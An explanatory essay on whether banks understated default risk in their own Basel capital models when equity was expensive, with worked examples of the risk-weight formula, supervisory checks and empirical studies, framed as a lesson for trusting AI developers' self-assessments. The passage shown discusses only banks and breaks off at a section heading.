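# Did banks understate risk in their own models when capital was costly, and what does that predict for AI developers?

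## How a bank's own default estimates set its capital

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors or other lenders. Regulators require a minimum amount, and since 2007 they have let large banks calculate part of that minimum from their own estimates of how likely each borrower is to default. Lower estimates reduce the capital a bank needs. Economists have since compared the estimates with what happened to the loans, and several conclude that banks reported too little risk, especially banks that were short of capital. Yet these banks' shareholders stood to lose money on bad loans, which should have given the banks a reason to be careful. Companies that develop AI systems now assess the dangers of their own products, and the results help decide which safeguards they must apply, so the banks' record is relevant to how much anyone should rely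 on those assessments.

### What capital is for

Suppose a bank has lent out €100, €92 from depositors and €8 from shareholders. The shareholders' €8 is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5, the capital shrinks to €3 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay €10, the capital is gone and the bank is €2 short of what it owes. The bank has lent out its capital along with the deposits rather than keeping it as cash, and capital absorbs losses because shareholders, unlike depositors, have no right to their money back.

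Some loans go bad every year. A bank covers these expected losses with the interest it charges and with provisions, which are money set aside for bad loans. Capital is for much worse years, when losses exceed the expected level. This division comes from *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), published by the Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that writes the international capital rules. National authorities then put those rules into force.

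Left to itself, a bank would probably choose less capital than is good for everyone else. Its shareholders have limited liability, so in the example they can lose at most €8. Any further loss falls on depositors, the deposit insurer that compensates them, or a government that rescues the bank. Insured depositors, and other creditors who expect a bailout, have little reason to ask how risky the bank is. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), these safety nets prevent needless runs on banks but also encourage banks to take more risk and to borrow more than society would want. A capital requirement makes the shareholders bear more of the loss.

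In a single year, a bank could in principle lose everything it has lent, but the Basel Committee considers it inefficient to hold capital against so unlikely an event. The Committee also acknowledges that banks have an incentive to keep capital low, because this frees resources for profitable investment. The rules have to set an amount between these extremes, and that amount should depend on how risky the bank's loans are.

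### From fixed weights to the bank's own models

The first international capital standard, the 1988 Basel accord (Basel I), measured risk crudely. A bank multiplied each asset by a percentage, called its risk weight, and added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. It had to hold capital of at least 8% of that total. The five risk weights were 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. An ordinary corporate loan had a weight of 100%, so a €1 million loan required €80,000 of capital however likely the borrower was to default.

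But the shaky company paid more interest. As Behn and colleagues recount, critics soon objected that Basel I gave banks a reason to pick the riskier borrowers within each category, since these brought in more income for the same capital.

The Basel Committee responded to that objection with Basel II, which it published in 2004 and which took effect in Germany in 2007. The Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006) kept the 8% minimum but made greater use of banks' own risk assessments, which the Committee called a significant innovation. Banks could choose between two methods.

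Under the standardised approach the regulator still sets the weights, but they depend on the borrower's credit rating. The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of Basel II on minimum capital, sets a weight of 20% for loans to companies rated AA− or better, 50% for those in the A range, 100% from BBB+ down to BB−, and 150% below that. Loans to unrated companies get 100%. Hardly any German companies had a rating (0.1% of the firms in Behn and colleagues' sample), so for corporate lending there the standardised approach was practically the same as Basel I.

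The internal-ratings approach (IRB) bases the weight on four quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within one year. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe when it defaults, including any part of a credit line it is likely to draw before then. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of this amount the bank will not recover. Maturity is the time the loan still has to run. Multiplying the first three gives the expected loss. If a company has a PD of 0.38% and would owe €8 million at default, of which the bank would lose 45%, the expected loss over a year is €13,680.

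In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the PD, and the regulator supplies standard values for the rest, such as 45% for the LGD of an ordinary unsecured corporate loan and two and a half years for maturity. In the advanced version, the bank estimates all four. Of the 45 German banks that adopted the internal-ratings approach, 17 used the foundation version, 18 used the advanced one, and 10 used both for different portfolios. The adopters were the largest banks, because the necessary systems were expensive. They were a small fraction of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues study, but they accounted for about half of the loans. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) explains that in the United States, Basel II was compulsory for banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure.

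Most research on the subject focuses on the PD because it describes the borrower, whereas LGD can legitimately differ between banks if one has better collateral or is better at recovering debts. Loan contracts commonly contain cross-default clauses, under which a company that defaults on one loan is in default on all of them, so every bank that lends to the company is estimating the chance of the same event.

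### The risk-weight formula

The bank supplies the inputs and the Committee supplies the formula that turns them into capital. For a corporate loan, the requirement K, as a share of the exposure at default, is:

K = [ LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD ] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

where

R = 0.24 × e^(−50 × PD) + 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

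N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse. M is the maturity in years. (The official expression for R has an extra divisor so close to 1 that it changes nothing, and R is up to 0.04 lower for companies with annual sales below €50 million.)

The central part of the formula converts the default rate of a normal year into the default rate of a terrible one. It uses the economist Robert Merton's idea that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. For example, the median PD in the German data is 0.38%. If changes in asset values follow a normal distribution, a company with this PD defaults when its assets do worse than 2.67 standard deviations below average, which is G(PD). The formula then assumes a year so bad for the whole economy that only one year in a thousand is worse. That is a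 shock of 3.09 standard deviations, or G(0.999). The correlation R, here 0.22, measures how closely the company's asset values follow the economy. In the terrible year, a smaller setback of its own is enough to make the company default, and its default point moves to 1.38 standard deviations below average. N converts that into a probability of 8.3%, or about 83 defaults among a thousand such borrowers, compared with about four in a normal year.

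In the terrible year, an LGD of 45% means the bank loses 3.75% of what it has lent. The formula subtracts the expected loss of 0.17%, which provisions and interest should already cover, leaving 3.58%. It then multiplies this by a maturity adjustment, because a borrower with a longer loan has more time to deteriorate. The adjustment is 1 for a one-year loan and 1.37 for this two-and-a-half-year loan, which raises the requirement to 4.89%.

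To get the risk weight, a bank multiplies K by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, and then by a scaling factor of 1.06. The Basel Committee added this factor to keep total capital in the banking system about where it had been under Basel I. The resulting risk weight is 65%, and the required capital is 8% of the risk-weighted amount, or 5.19% of the loan.

Behn and colleagues use the same loan to show how an error in the PD changes the capital a bank must hold. If the reported PD of 0.38% is 22% too low, the correct PD is 0.49%, the risk weight should be 73%, and the bank should hold capital equal to 5.85% of the loan. If it is 29% too low, the correct PD is 0.54%, the risk weight should be 76%, and capital should be 6.09%. On an unsecured loan of €10 million, the bank would hold €66,000 too little in the first case and €90,000 too little in the second.

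Capital in this example rises by 12.5% to 17.5%, which is a good deal less than the rise in the PD. The relation between the two is a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The formula gives these values for an LGD of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years, with the scaling factor included:

| PD | Default rate in the terrible year | Risk weight | Capital per €100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
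| 0.05% | 2.0% | 21% | €1.67 |
| 0.10% | 3.4% | 31% | €2.51 |
| 0.38% | 8.3% | 65% | €5.19 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 98% | €7.83 |
| 5% | 28.4% | 159% | €12.71 |
| 10% | 41.2% | 205% | €16.37 |

Raising a default estimate from 0.05% to 0.10% adds about 85 cents of capital per €100, while the same rise of 0.05 percentage points between 5% and 10% adds less than 4 cents.

Several features of the formula produce this shape. A terrible year multiplies a PD of 0.05% by about forty but a PD of 10% by only about four, as the higher PD has less room to rise before it reaches 100%. The Committee also assumed that weak companies mostly fail for reasons specific to them, while strong ones fail because of the economy, so R falls from 0.24 at the lowest PDs towards 0.12 at high ones. The maturity factor is 1.75 at a PD of 0.05% but 1.10 at 10%, because safe borrowers have more room to be downgraded. The formula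 also subtracts expected loss, which rises in proportion to the PD, so it subtracts more for risky borrowers.

The curve affects where one would look for understatement, and researchers have read it in two ways. Behn and colleagues expect the temptation to be greatest for the safest borrowers, where a tiny reduction in the PD saves a lot of capital; they assume that shading an estimate costs the bank about as much at one level of PD as at another. Plosser and Santos point out that on a risky loan a bank needs a larger change in the PD to achieve a given saving. Both are right about the arithmetic. A bank that lowers a PD from 0.10% to 0.05% saves 85 cents per €100, and to save as much on a borrower at 10% it would have to take off more than a full percentage point. Whether that makes large understatements more likely among safe borrowers or among risky ones depends on what supervisors notice,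 a change in percentage points or a change in proportion, and the formula is silent on that. (A bank cannot go all the way down the curve: Basel II set a floor of 0.03% for corporate PDs, and the current rules of the Basel Committee put it at 0.05%.)

The Basel Committee set the formula's standard at one year in a thousand partly to leave a margin for errors in the banks' estimates. But the formula applies that margin to whatever PD the bank reports, so a PD that is too low shrinks the margin along with the rest of the requirement. The calibration assumes that reported PDs match actual default rates on average. If they are too low, the bank holds less capital than the regulator intended, and its published capital ratio looks better than it should. Under Basel II, a bank whose provisions fall short of its expected losses must also deduct the difference from its capital. Expected losses are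 calculated from the PD, so a lower estimate reduces that deduction too.

### How supervisors approve a model

A bank needed its supervisor's permission to use its own PDs under the internal-ratings approach, and the approval process was slow. Behn and colleagues describe how it worked in Germany.

The bank first submitted a plan that divided its lending into portfolios, such as mortgages, loans to small firms or loans to large corporations, and set out when each would move to the new approach. The full move could take no more than five years. For each portfolio, the bank had to show that it had already used the risk models internally for at least three years and that they were suitable for measuring and managing credit risk. The three-year rule served to collect data and also to discourage manipulation, because a model that loan officers use to decide whom to lend to is harder to distort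 than one used only for reporting to the regulator.

Supervisors then examined the models, roughly in the order applications arrived, and gave permission one portfolio at a time. They held back portfolios whose models performed poorly or had too little data. Once they approved a portfolio, every loan in it moved permanently to the model-based approach, and the bank could not move individual loans in or out. The bank then had to validate the models every year and adjust them if the estimates were inconsistent with actual defaults or losses.

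These constraints rule out the crudest ways of gaming the system but still leave banks a good deal of discretion. A model for corporate loans typically uses past defaults to estimate how the risk of default depends on figures in a company's accounts, such as its debt, profits and sales growth. It may also include judgements about the quality of the management or the company's competitive position. Loan officers can override the result if they find it unreasonable, although a supervisor may demand a revision if they do so too often. Many banks have more than a hundred such models, with thousands of parameters in total. A supervisor can check whether a model ranks borrowers sensibly, but will find it much harder to establish that each modelling choice was the most accurate one available rather than a defensible one that happened to save capital.

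Because the rollout was gradual, for several years the same bank had some portfolios whose PDs determined its capital and others, still awaiting approval, whose PDs did not. The bank reported PDs for both, which researchers later found useful.

### What "understated" can mean

People who argue over whether banks understated risk are often arguing about different claims, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

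The most modest claim is that banks disagree about the same borrower. If one bank reports a probability of default (PD) of 0.4% for a company and another reports 0.8%, they can't both be right. This is clear before any defaults occur, and the state of the economy can't explain the gap because both banks are assessing the same company at the same time. Plosser and Santos take large loans that several banks made jointly and compare each bank's estimate with the median for that loan. This comparison can't show which bank is wrong. The 0.4% estimate may be accurate and the other bank too cautious. The comparison would also find nothing if every bank reported half the true PD.

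A stronger claim is that the estimates were lower than the default rates that followed. This claim matters most for a bank's safety, because a PD that is too low leaves the bank with too little capital, whatever the reason for the error. It is hard to establish, because a single company either defaults or doesn't, so a test needs thousands of loans. It also needs more than one year of data, because default rates vary with the economy. Under the capital formula, borrowers with an accurate PD of 0.38% default at a rate of 8.3% in a terrible year, and an ordinary recession has a milder version of the same effect. Behn and colleagues therefore expect even honestly estimated PDs, which banks derive from past data, to be too low in a downturn and too high in a recovery. Estimates that stay too low through both are much harder to explain by bad luck.

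Default rates can't prove that banks knew their estimates were too low, however many years they cover, because a bank with a bad model and a bank that deliberately understated risk would produce the same record. Proving it requires other evidence of what the bank believed. Behn and colleagues use interest rates to distinguish misjudgement from conscious underreporting, since a bank that reports a borrower as safe but charges it the rate for a risky one has apparently made two assessments. Plosser and Santos consider a more innocent possibility, that some banks are less cautious than others. Such a bank might both hold little capital and report low probabilities of default, without the shortage of capital having caused the low estimates.

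The line between an honest mistake and a deliberate one is also not sharp. A bank may have several models that its supervisor would accept and choose the one that requires the least capital. Every PD it reports is then the true output of an approved model, and no employee has to believe that any figure is false. This is still strategic understatement, because the figures are low for the bank's benefit, but it is not lying in the usual sense. Behn and colleagues interpret their own findings similarly, as evidence that banks exploited the discretion the rules allowed them, not that they committed outright fraud.

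## The view that banks' estimates are honest

The Basel Committee expected the internal-ratings approach (IRB) to tempt some banks to understate risk. It let banks use their own estimates anyway, because lenders lose money when they misjudge borrowers and know far more about those borrowers than a supervisor does. The Committee sought to make banks base their lending on the same estimates they reported, so that a false estimate would hurt their business. People who trust the models add that banks report different levels of risk largely because they hold different loans, and that an estimate can be too low without anyone intending it.

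### The use test

Basel II turned the idea into a requirement called the use test. A bank's ratings and its estimates of default and loss "must play an essential role" in how it approves credit, manages risk, allocates capital internally and governs itself. A bank may not build a rating system only to qualify for the internal-ratings approach and use it only to calculate capital.

In *The IRB Use Test* (2006), a newsletter for banks and supervisors, the Committee reasoned that if the estimates served only to set regulatory capital, a bank might try to minimise the requirement instead of measuring risk accurately. It would also have little internal reason to keep the figures accurate and up to date. The Committee expected loan officers and managers who depend on the figures every day to notice bad ones and object, which would put "continuous pressure on the quality" of the estimates.

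The earlier €10 million loan gives a rough idea of how strong that pressure might be. The true probability of default is 0.54%, but the bank reports 0.38%. If it also uses 0.38% to set the interest rate, and the loss given default is 45%, it charges €7,200 a year too little to cover expected losses. In return it can hold €90,000 less capital and fund that part of the loan with debt. If shareholders' money costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than debt, this saves €4,500, so understating the risk leaves the bank worse off. It would break even if the difference were 8 points. The use test should therefore deter a bank that can raise capital at an ordinary price, though perhaps not one for which capital is very expensive. It does not deter a bank that can report 0.38% to its supervisor while charging the borrower for 0.54%.

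Whether a bank can do that depends on how strictly supervisors apply the test, and the final rule was looser than the Basel Committee's earlier draft. It lets a bank use different figures for different purposes, provided the bank documents the differences and shows its supervisor that they are reasonable. A bank can have good reasons to use different figures. To price a five-year loan, for instance, it needs the chance of default over five years, not one. The Committee told supervisors to be concerned if a bank had exploited the flexibility of the rules to get "artificially low capital requirements" that didn't match how it measured risk internally. It also told them that a shortfall in one process did not mean the bank had failed the whole test.

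*The use test for internal ratings-based approaches under Basel II* (2006) sets out what the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's bank supervisor, would require of banks. The HKMA first proposed that banks use their rating systems for two years before using them to calculate capital requirements, then cut this to one year for banks adopting the foundation version between 2007 and 2009. It did so mainly because other countries planned to do the same and it wanted to treat local and foreign banks alike. German supervisors required three years. At the start, a bank in Hong Kong had to show that it used its ratings to approve loans, to monitor them, and to report on credit risk to its board and senior managers. The bank could begin using them for pricing, provisions and staff pay later.

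The HKMA's evidence requirements were fairly demanding. Ratings had to have a direct and observable influence on decisions, and a rating that staff consulted only for reference would not normally count. Staff had to be able to explain how they used the ratings, and internal auditors had to check that use. Still, a bank could pass at first without using its reported PDs to set interest rates, where understating them would most directly cost the bank money.

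In a summary of their 2017 study of Europe's 50 largest banking groups for the economics site VoxEU, Bruno, Nocera and Resti describe another harm from distorting the figures. Internal ratings have become a common language within banks. The commercial side uses them to set targets, risk managers use them to set limits, and both use them to report problems to the board. Top managers who know that the ratings are biased will stop trusting them. Bruno and colleagues were arguing against regulators who wanted to impose minimum values on the estimates, but the argument applies equally to a bank that biases its own figures downwards.

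All of this assumes that the losses matter to the people who control the estimates. Researchers have since compared banks whose owners had more to lose with banks whose owners had less.

### How much of the variation comes from the loans

Risk weights vary widely between banks, which is one reason people began to distrust the models. In June 2012 the average risk weight on credit exposures was 11% at one large international bank and 62% at another. But a bank that mostly lends against houses ought to have a lower average than one that mostly lends to small companies.

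The Basel Committee tried to separate differences in banks' assets from differences in their modelling in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), which used confidential supervisory data on more than 100 major banks. It concluded that up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights came from differences in assets, both in the mix of broad classes, such as mortgages and corporate loans, and in the mix within each class.

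A comparison with the older rules supports this. Under Basel I, regulators fixed the weights, so a bank could not lower them by modelling. Yet among the 67 banks with figures under both sets of rules, average risk weights under Basel I ranged from 22% to 64%. Banks with high averages under Basel I also tended to have high averages under Basel II, with a correlation of 0.70. The averages varied more under Basel II, as one would expect of rules meant to respond more to risk.

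The Committee attributed the remaining variation to the practices of banks and supervisors. Some of these practices do not involve a bank's judgement of its borrowers. For example, some national authorities set a floor under total capital, and many banks still used the standardised approach for part of their lending.

To isolate the banks' judgement, the Committee asked 32 large banking groups to rate the same governments, banks and companies. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The Committee then calculated how far each bank's capital ratio would move from 10% if the bank replaced its own risk weights with the median ones. The ratio moved by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by up to two points, up or down, for the most extreme banks. This is reassuring about most of the banks, but two points is a fifth of the capital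 of a bank at 10%.

The Basel Committee acknowledged that nobody knows the true risk of a loan portfolio. A difference in risk-weighted assets may or may not reflect a difference in risk, and two banks with identical figures may both have relied on faulty estimates.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that sets common standards for bank supervision, makes similar comparisons every year. Its older reports estimated how much of the variation comes from differences in the banks' loans, by recalculating each bank's capital charge as if it had an average portfolio. Suppose a bank has a charge of 5% on its healthy loans and 30% on loans already in default. If a fifth of its lending is in default, its overall charge is 10%. If the average share in default across all banks is about a third, the EBA recalculates the charge with that share and gets 13%. The reports also adjusted for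 the mix of loan classes in the same way. *Results from the 2021 Benchmarking Exercise* applied this method to 84 banks and found that the standard deviation of their charges fell by 58% after both adjustments. The fall was 65% in the previous year's sample.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the Basel Committee's three quarters, because the EBA measured a somewhat different charge and a different group of banks. Measuring variation by variance (the square of the standard deviation) would change the 58% to 82%. The remainder is not a measure of manipulation, since, as the EBA noted, it also contains real differences in risk within each class of loans, and differences in business strategy and in how national supervisors read the rules.

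The latest results, from the EBA (2026), use data from the end of 2024 and don't give one overall share. The EBA sorted banks into four groups by how often their borrowers had defaulted over ten years, and checked whether groups with more defaults also reported higher PDs. On the whole they did, but the groups overlapped heavily, and the EBA judged that the borrowers' risk alone did not justify so wide a spread. Differences in risk explained LGDs even less well. For loans to companies, the size of the loan relative to its collateral explained only 15% of the variance in LGDs between banks. In announcing the results, the EBA (2026) said only that default rates "can partly explain PD variability", and it reported that the spread of PDs had narrowed in several classes of lending since 2015.

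National supervisors also gave the EBA their verdicts on estimates that differed from those of other banks. They considered almost half of these estimates adequate. In several portfolios they found 10 to 13% to be too low without justification, but they rarely found more than 5% to be unjustifiably high. Random errors should be too low about as often as too high. Some of the imbalance may arise because EU law requires supervisors to act on underestimates of capital, which gives them more reason to look for those. Honest mistakes also tend to be on the low side, for reasons unrelated to capital.

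### Whether the estimates track risk

The most direct evidence in the banks' favour comes from comparing their estimates with actual defaults. At the end of 2024, banks' average estimated probability of default was higher than the average default rate of the previous ten years in every class of lending the EBA examined. But those ten years contained nothing like the 2008 financial crisis. European regulators had also been making banks repair their models since 2016, so the result is better evidence about the repaired models than about the original ones.

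Banks also estimate PDs for their accounts, to determine how much to set aside for bad loans. These are usually lower than their regulatory PDs, the ones used for capital. If banks shaded only their regulatory PDs, one would expect the opposite. Among 42 banks that used the advanced version of the internal-ratings approach for companies, the median bank's accounting PD was 81% of its regulatory PD. At about a quarter of banks, the accounting PD was higher.

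The EBA thinks the gap may come from the safety margins and minimum values that apply only to regulatory PDs. Accounting PDs also respond more to the current state of the economy. A bank might have a reason to understate both figures, because a low accounting PD means smaller provisions and higher reported profits. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that banks in general produce a separate, lower estimate for their regulators.

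In *Risk and Risk Weights*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Korsgaard (2019) found a closer connection between risk weights and risk than he had expected. He began with the EBA's 2018 stress test, in which 48 large banks projected their losses in a severe hypothetical recession. The risk weights the banks reported before the test explained just over half of the variation in projected losses. But the banks made the projections themselves, often with the same models they used for risk weights or similar ones, and a model that leaves out a risk in one calculation will probably leave it out in the other.

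So Korsgaard used the stock market to estimate how much the value of each bank's assets fluctuates. He multiplied the volatility of the bank's share price by its equity as a proportion of its assets. Across 114 listed European banks between 2008 and 2018, this measure explained 35% of the variation in average risk weights. It explained more among banks with internal models (37%) than among banks on the standardised approach (23%). The connection was closest in the last three years of the period, which Korsgaard finds hard to reconcile with the idea that banks were gradually adjusting their models to save capital.

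However, Korsgaard found no relation between risk weights and share-price volatility alone, so the link between risk weights and estimated asset volatility must come largely through the equity ratio. A bank that reports low risk weights is allowed to operate with less equity. This could lower its estimated asset volatility even if its assets were no safer, unless investors recognized that the risk weights were too low and the share price became more volatile to match.

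His comparison with later loan losses avoids this problem and is less favourable to internal models. Among banks on the standardised approach, average risk weights explained an additional 14 percentage points of the variation in the next year's loan losses, compared with 6 points among banks with internal models. For losses three years ahead, the gains were 21 and 6 points. The cruder standardised weights predicted losses better, although internal models are meant to measure risk more finely. Banks with internal models also had average risk weights about 6 percentage points lower than other banks with the same asset volatility. Korsgaard concludes that risk weights reflect risk, but leaves open whether they do so any better with internal models.

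He also cites two studies favourable to internal ratings. Barakova and Palvia (2014), in *Do Banks' Internal Basel Risk Estimates Reflect Risk?*, found a high correlation between banks' risk estimates and loan performance. Cucinelli and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Risk in European Banks*, found signs of stronger risk management at banks that used internal models. Bruno and colleagues add that banks that relied more on internal ratings cut their corporate lending more between 2008 and 2014, and they take this as a sign that the ratings reflected the rise in credit risk. Yet, as they also reported on VoxEU, average risk weights at Europe's largest banks fell over the same years, while credit risk rose in most countries.

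A high correlation with defaults shows that a model separates good borrowers from bad ones, but not that its estimates are at the right level. If a bank reported exactly half the true PD for every borrower, its estimates would correlate perfectly with the true PDs, but the bank would hold too little capital. The model would still be quite useful for deciding whom to lend to, so the use test would do little to expose the understatement unless the bank also used the PDs to set interest rates.

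### How an honest estimate can be too low

Defaults by large companies, banks and governments are rare, so their probability is hard to estimate. The Basel Committee suggested in 2013 that the lack of data on such borrowers might account for some of the disagreement between banks. For example, suppose a bank lends to 500 companies, each with a true annual probability of default (PD) of 0.2%. It should expect one default a year, or five in five years. By chance alone, about one such bank in eight would see two defaults or fewer over the five years and estimate the PD at 0.08% or less. Roughly as many would see eight or more and estimate it at 0.32% or above. Chance therefore explains why honest banks disagree, but not why their estimates would be too low on average.

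The economic cycle can make many banks' honest estimates too low at the same time. Default rates are modest in most years and very high in a few, so the long-run average is well above the rate in an ordinary year. The Basel capital formula implies that, for borrowers with a long-run default probability of 0.38%, the default rate is below 0.38% in about three years out of four and is only 0.13% in the median year. A bank whose records cover a few quiet years will see too few defaults, and so will its competitors, because they lend in the same economy.

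Supervisors know about this and require banks to use long-run averages. But a bank can't average over a recession that its data don't include, and corrections take time. The EBA observed that default rates on most loans to households and small businesses had been rising since 2022, and that in some cases banks' estimated probabilities of default had risen by less. It gave slow recalibration and the use of long averages as reasons why estimates can lag behind default rates.

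Another kind of honest error comes from competition between lenders. Economists call it the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. Imagine that three banks assess a company with a true PD of 1%. Each bank's estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average, but it has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the lowest interest rate and gets the loan. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of three estimates is on average 0.846 standard deviations below the truth:

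1% − 0.846 × 0.3% ≈ 0.75%

The winning bank records a PD of about 0.75%. If this happens with many such companies, the loans on banks' books will have an average recorded PD of 0.75% but will default at a rate of 1%, even though no bank has deliberately lowered an estimate. The higher estimates that would have brought the average up to 1% were made by the banks that lost the business. Under the capital formula, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years, the winning bank holds €7.02 of capital per €100 lent, instead of the €7.83 required at a PD of 1%.

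More competition makes the error larger. The expected PD on the books is 0.83% with two lenders, 0.65% with five, and 0.54% with ten. The error is smaller if the banks make the same mistakes, and they may well do so when they read the same company accounts and use similar models. With three lenders, the recorded PD rises to 0.82% if half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them.

A bank can also learn to correct for this. If its yearly validation compares its PDs with defaults on the loans it made, the bank should eventually discover that the PDs are too low. But with 1,000 of these loans, it would expect seven or eight defaults in a year and get about ten, a difference that could easily be chance. It would need many more loans or several years of data to be sure. So the winner's curse could plausibly explain an error of this size in a new model, but it becomes a weaker explanation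 the longer the model has been in use.

### What honest error predicts

None of these errors depends on how much capital a bank has. A weakly capitalised bank has been through the same economy as its competitors, and its lack of capital doesn't reduce the number of years its records cover. If the estimates are honest, weakly capitalised banks should therefore understate risk no more than other banks do, whereas if understatement is strategic, they should understate it more, because each euro of capital they save is worth more to them. Honest errors should also be about the same whether or not the PD determines a bank's capital for a portfolio. Researchers later tested this second prediction with German data.

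A simple comparison of risk weights with capital ratios can hide a connection between understatement and scarce capital. Bruno and colleagues found lower risk weights at banks with larger capital cushions, which seems to support the honest view. But lower risk weights automatically raise a bank's capital ratio, which could produce this pattern even if scarce capital leads banks to understate risk. So could the explanation Bruno and colleagues give, which is that banks that gain more from reducing their risk weights have to keep a bigger buffer above the minimum.

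The opposite result would not settle the matter either. The bank with the most optimistic model wins the most loans, and a bank that grows quickly can run short of capital. Its low estimates would then have caused the shortage, without any intent to mislead. This explanation is less convincing if the same bank lowers its estimates after losing capital for an unrelated reason, or if it reports a lower PD than other banks that have lent to the same company.

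## The view that banks understate risk when capital is costly

A bank that reports a lower probability of default (PD) to its supervisor can fund its loans with less of its shareholders' money, but its expected losses stay the same. A bank with €1 billion of corporate loans whose true PD is 0.49% should expect to lose about €2.2 million a year if it loses 45% of what a borrower owes at default. If it reports a PD of 0.38%, it should still expect to lose €2.2 million, because the same companies will default on the same loans.

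This is the main reply to the argument that losses keep lenders honest. Loss exposure, the share of a possible loss borne by the people who control the estimate, gives them a reason to find out how risky a borrower is and to turn down a bad loan. It gives them a reason to report what they found only if the reported figure also guides the lending, for instance by setting the interest rate. The use test only partly ensures that it does, since a bank can pass the test and still price loans using a different figure.

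Reporting low risk can even reduce what shareholders stand to lose. Suppose a bank has lent €100 and loses €10 in a very bad year. If shareholders have put in €8, they lose all of it, and depositors or their insurer lose €2. If low risk estimates have allowed the bank to operate with only €6 from shareholders, the same loss takes €6 from them and €4 from depositors or their insurer.

Understating risk makes a bank more likely to fail, and its owners may have more to lose than the money they have put in. A bank with loyal customers can expect years of profit, which it forfeits if it closes. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, counts this loss among the forces that restrain banks, along with a dislike of risk and the danger of sudden withdrawals. His argument requires only that some banks would still choose to hold less capital than the regulator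 wants, so that the requirement affects them.

### What a low report is worth

A bank gains more from understating risk when equity is more expensive. In an invented example, a bank with €1 billion of loans should apply a risk weight of 73%, but its low estimates of default probability give it 65%. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs €52 million of equity instead of €58.4 million, so it can replace €6.4 million of equity with debt. If equity costs 8 percentage points a year more than debt, the bank gains about €0.5 million a year. If equity is so scarce that it costs 25 points more than debt, the gain is €1.6 million a year.

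The bank has to weigh this gain against the expected penalty, which is the penalty for understating risk multiplied by the chance that its supervisor detects it. If the chance is 10% a year and the penalty is €10 million, counting fines, extra capital charges and the cost of rebuilding the model, the expected penalty is €1 million a year. A bank that pays 8 points extra for equity gains about €0.5 million a year from understating, so it is better off reporting honestly. A bank that pays 25 points extra comes out €0.6 million ahead by understating, even if the two banks have identical loans and equally scrupulous managers.

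If the bank also uses the reported PD to set interest rates, it undercharges borrowers by about €0.5 million a year. The bank with scarce capital still gains €1.1 million, slightly more than the expected penalty, so the use test can fail to deter it from understating risk even if it uses the same figures for everything.

The extra cost of 25 points, which may sound extreme, can be profit the bank gives up rather than money it pays to investors. A bank that is close to its minimum capital and can't easily sell new shares has to turn away loans, and it loses the profit on them. In Colliard's model, the bank has a fixed amount of equity, so a lower requirement lets it lend more. With €58.4 million of equity, the bank in the example can lend €1 billion at a risk weight of 73% and €1.12 billion at 65%.

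Boyarchenko, Hachem and Kleymenova (2025), in *The Theory of Financial Stability Meets Reality*, describe the trade-off more generally. They are concerned with the discretion that accounting rules give banks, but the reasoning carries over to risk estimates. A bank has a true capital ratio k and can raise its reported ratio by an amount ξ, at a cost c(ξ). It meets a requirement α if k + ξ is at least α. V(k) is the value of the bank's capital ratio to its owners, and it falls once k exceeds the level they would choose for themselves. A bank that finds it worthwhile to inflate its ratio does so up to the point where

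c′(ξ) = −V′(α − ξ)

The left side is the cost of faking a little more capital, and the right side is what the owners would give up by actually providing that capital. When real capital is expensive, the right side is larger and the bank fakes more.

The same equation shows that a bank meets a stricter requirement partly with real capital and partly by inflating its ratio. If the cost of inflating the ratio and the cost of real capital rise equally fast, the split is half and half. Raising the requirement by one percentage point then makes the bank safer, but only by half as much as the rise in its published ratio suggests.

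### Whether equity is really expensive

All of this assumes that equity costs a bank more than debt, which some economists dispute, the best known being Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) summarises their argument that more equity would not hold back a bank's business, because it would also make the bank's borrowing cheaper. Admati and other co-authors also argue that each shareholder bears less risk when a bank has more equity, so shareholders should require a lower return. For example, if the value of a bank's assets typically rises or falls by €2 in a year, its shareholders gain or lose 25% on equity of €8 but only 12.5% on equity of €16. Equity may therefore look expensive at banks because they have so little of it.

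Bankers disagree. In December 2023 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told a US Senate committee that a proposal to raise large banks' capital requirements by 2 percentage points would lead many banks to stop offering some products and other banks to charge more for them.

The disagreement is partly about whose costs matter. Boyarchenko and colleagues read Admati's work as saying that bankers' complaints are irrelevant to policy, because bankers want the capital ratio that is best for the bank, while a regulator should want the one that is best for society. Debt can be cheap for a bank because interest payments reduce its taxes, or because insured depositors don't ask for higher rates when the bank becomes riskier. Shareholders gain from this at the expense of taxpayers or the deposit insurer, so society saves nothing when the bank uses debt. But the shareholders' gain is enough to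 give the bank a reason to understate risk.

Mariathasan and Merrouche acknowledge the dispute but assume that banks, on average, prefer to borrow heavily. They point out that banks lobby for lower capital requirements, which would be strange if equity cost them nothing extra. A weak bank may also avoid issuing shares because investors know less about its loans than it does and may suspect that it wants to raise money before bad news comes out. If Admati and Hellwig were right about the private cost as well as the social one, banks would have little to gain from understating risk, and researchers should not find more understatement among banks that are short of capital.

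### Why weak banks have less to fear

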